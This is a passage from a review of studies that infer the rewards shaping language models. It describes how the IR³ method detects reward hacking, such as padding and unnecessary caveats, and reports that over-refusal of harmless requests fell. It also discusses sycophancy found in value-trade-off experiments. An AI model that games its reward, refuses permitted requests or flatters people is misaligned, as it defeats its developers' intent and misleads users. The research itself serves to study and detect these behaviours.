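The uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the reward being a weighted sum of features, because uncertainty about the weights then has a larger effect on texts with unusually large feature values. The probe is therefore good at detecting unfamiliar text. It would be less useful for detecting a shortcut that was already in the training pairs, like the exclamation marks, because texts that use the shortcut would look familiar.

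The retraining test is more demanding because training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, including replies unlike any in the record. It can therefore expose faults in a reward that predicted the recorded pairs well. Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the average reward from each round's posterior. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

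Passing this test shows that the inferred reward can replace the true one when training starts from the same model and uses similar prompts. Any good toxicity classifier might also pass, even if it was built without looking at the trained model. Bou and colleagues compare their uncertainty measure with other ways of spotting the keywords, but they do not compare their reward with an explanation of the model's replies that uses no reward.

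### Finding reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, for instance by padding answers because the scoring network gives longer answers higher scores. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to detect it by reconstructing the reward and examining its parts.

They start from a known result about this kind of training. If training maximises the reward but penalises departures from the original model with weight β, the best policy satisfies

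reward(reply) / β = log(trained model's probability / original model's probability) + a constant for each prompt

The method estimates the reward by training a network to pick out one reply from the trained model among several from the original model (four by default). The network picks each reply with probability proportional to exp(reward). For example, if the trained model's reply has a reward of 2 and the other four have 0, the network picks correctly 65% of the time.

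Beigi and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B trained on five known rewards. The rank correlations between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results table gives it as the maximum.) The two rewards also matched on about 91% of the replies in the top tenth, where hacking is most likely. When the researchers trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' replies to the originals' in 46 to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

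A second network then splits the reward into a sum of contributions from thousands of features. Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if it raises the reward on known examples of hacking and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if a feature for repetition usually adds 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds an average of 0.7 on the hacked replies, it is three standard deviations above normal and they flag it. For length, they flagged 22 features, including ones for needless elaboration, restatement and unnecessary caveats.

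The total contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked reply above a clean one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the reward used in training. Penalising these features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it can't be relied on to find kinds of hacking nobody has anticipated. The labels also record which behaviour counts as hacking, which can't be inferred from the behaviour alone. If the scoring network gives higher scores to long answers, a reconstructed reward for length is correct, and only someone who knows what the developers wanted can call it a hack.

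Of the three studies, only the one by Beigi and colleagues includes a comparison model without a reward. They trained a copy of the original model to imitate the trained model's replies. GPT-4 preferred the copy's replies 38.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% for a model trained on the reconstructed reward. A third method, direct preference optimization, learns from the same pairs without building a separate reward, and it scored highest at 49.6%. The comparison measures how well each method reproduces a model, so it doesn't test whether a reward explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule does.

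All three studies looked for rewards in models trained with reinforcement learning, so they fill only the row for goal-seeking systems in a recovery table. Filling the other row would require models that learned the same manners without any reward, for example by imitating polite text. The formula above would assign those models a reward too, just as log π does for any policy, so a well-fitting reward would not be evidence that their training had used one.

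### Models told what to aim for

A researcher can also give a language model an objective in its instructions. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's cake that deserved one star. They fitted a reward with three weights, for being informative, making the friend feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

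Telling the models to be informative raised the inferred weight on information, as it should. Telling them to make the friend feel good mainly raised the weight on how the speaker comes across, rather than the weight on the friend's feelings. Murthy and colleagues interpret this pattern as sycophancy, but it could also mean that the fit does not separate the two weights properly. On held-out data, the fitted weights had about half the error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 against 0.06), but random weights are a weak baseline, and Murthy and colleagues did not test a model without a reward.

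*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a simpler objective. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sees a text map of a grid and has to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move every time in open grids, but only 67% of the time in mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model following a crude rule such as "go down and right".

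Other changes showed that the instruction did not fully explain the model's behaviour. The model always fetched the key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked the way. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. A reward with a small bonus for keys would fit these results, but so would a habit of approaching keys, perhaps learned from text about games.

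The researchers also compared the moves with the model's beliefs about the map. They trained a small network to predict what was in each cell from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The network's predictions were correct about 70% of the time and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. An average of 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were best moves on the map the network predicted.

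That figure needs a baseline, because several moves are often equally good, so some of the model's mistakes would be good moves even on an unrelated map. Over all moves, the real map predicted the model's choices better than the decoded map did (87% against 83%). It is also unclear whether the model uses the decoded information. When the researchers altered one layer at a time at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

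The study compares the model with a perfect navigator, but not with a fixed rule such as "step towards the goal square unless a wall is in the way". Much like the model, that rule makes no mistakes in an open grid and many in a maze, and it works equally well when the grid is rotated. The model's success with the locked door is evidence against the simplest version of the rule, which would never fetch a key. A more direct test would be to score the model only on steps where the shortest route leads away from the goal, since the rule gets all of those wrong.
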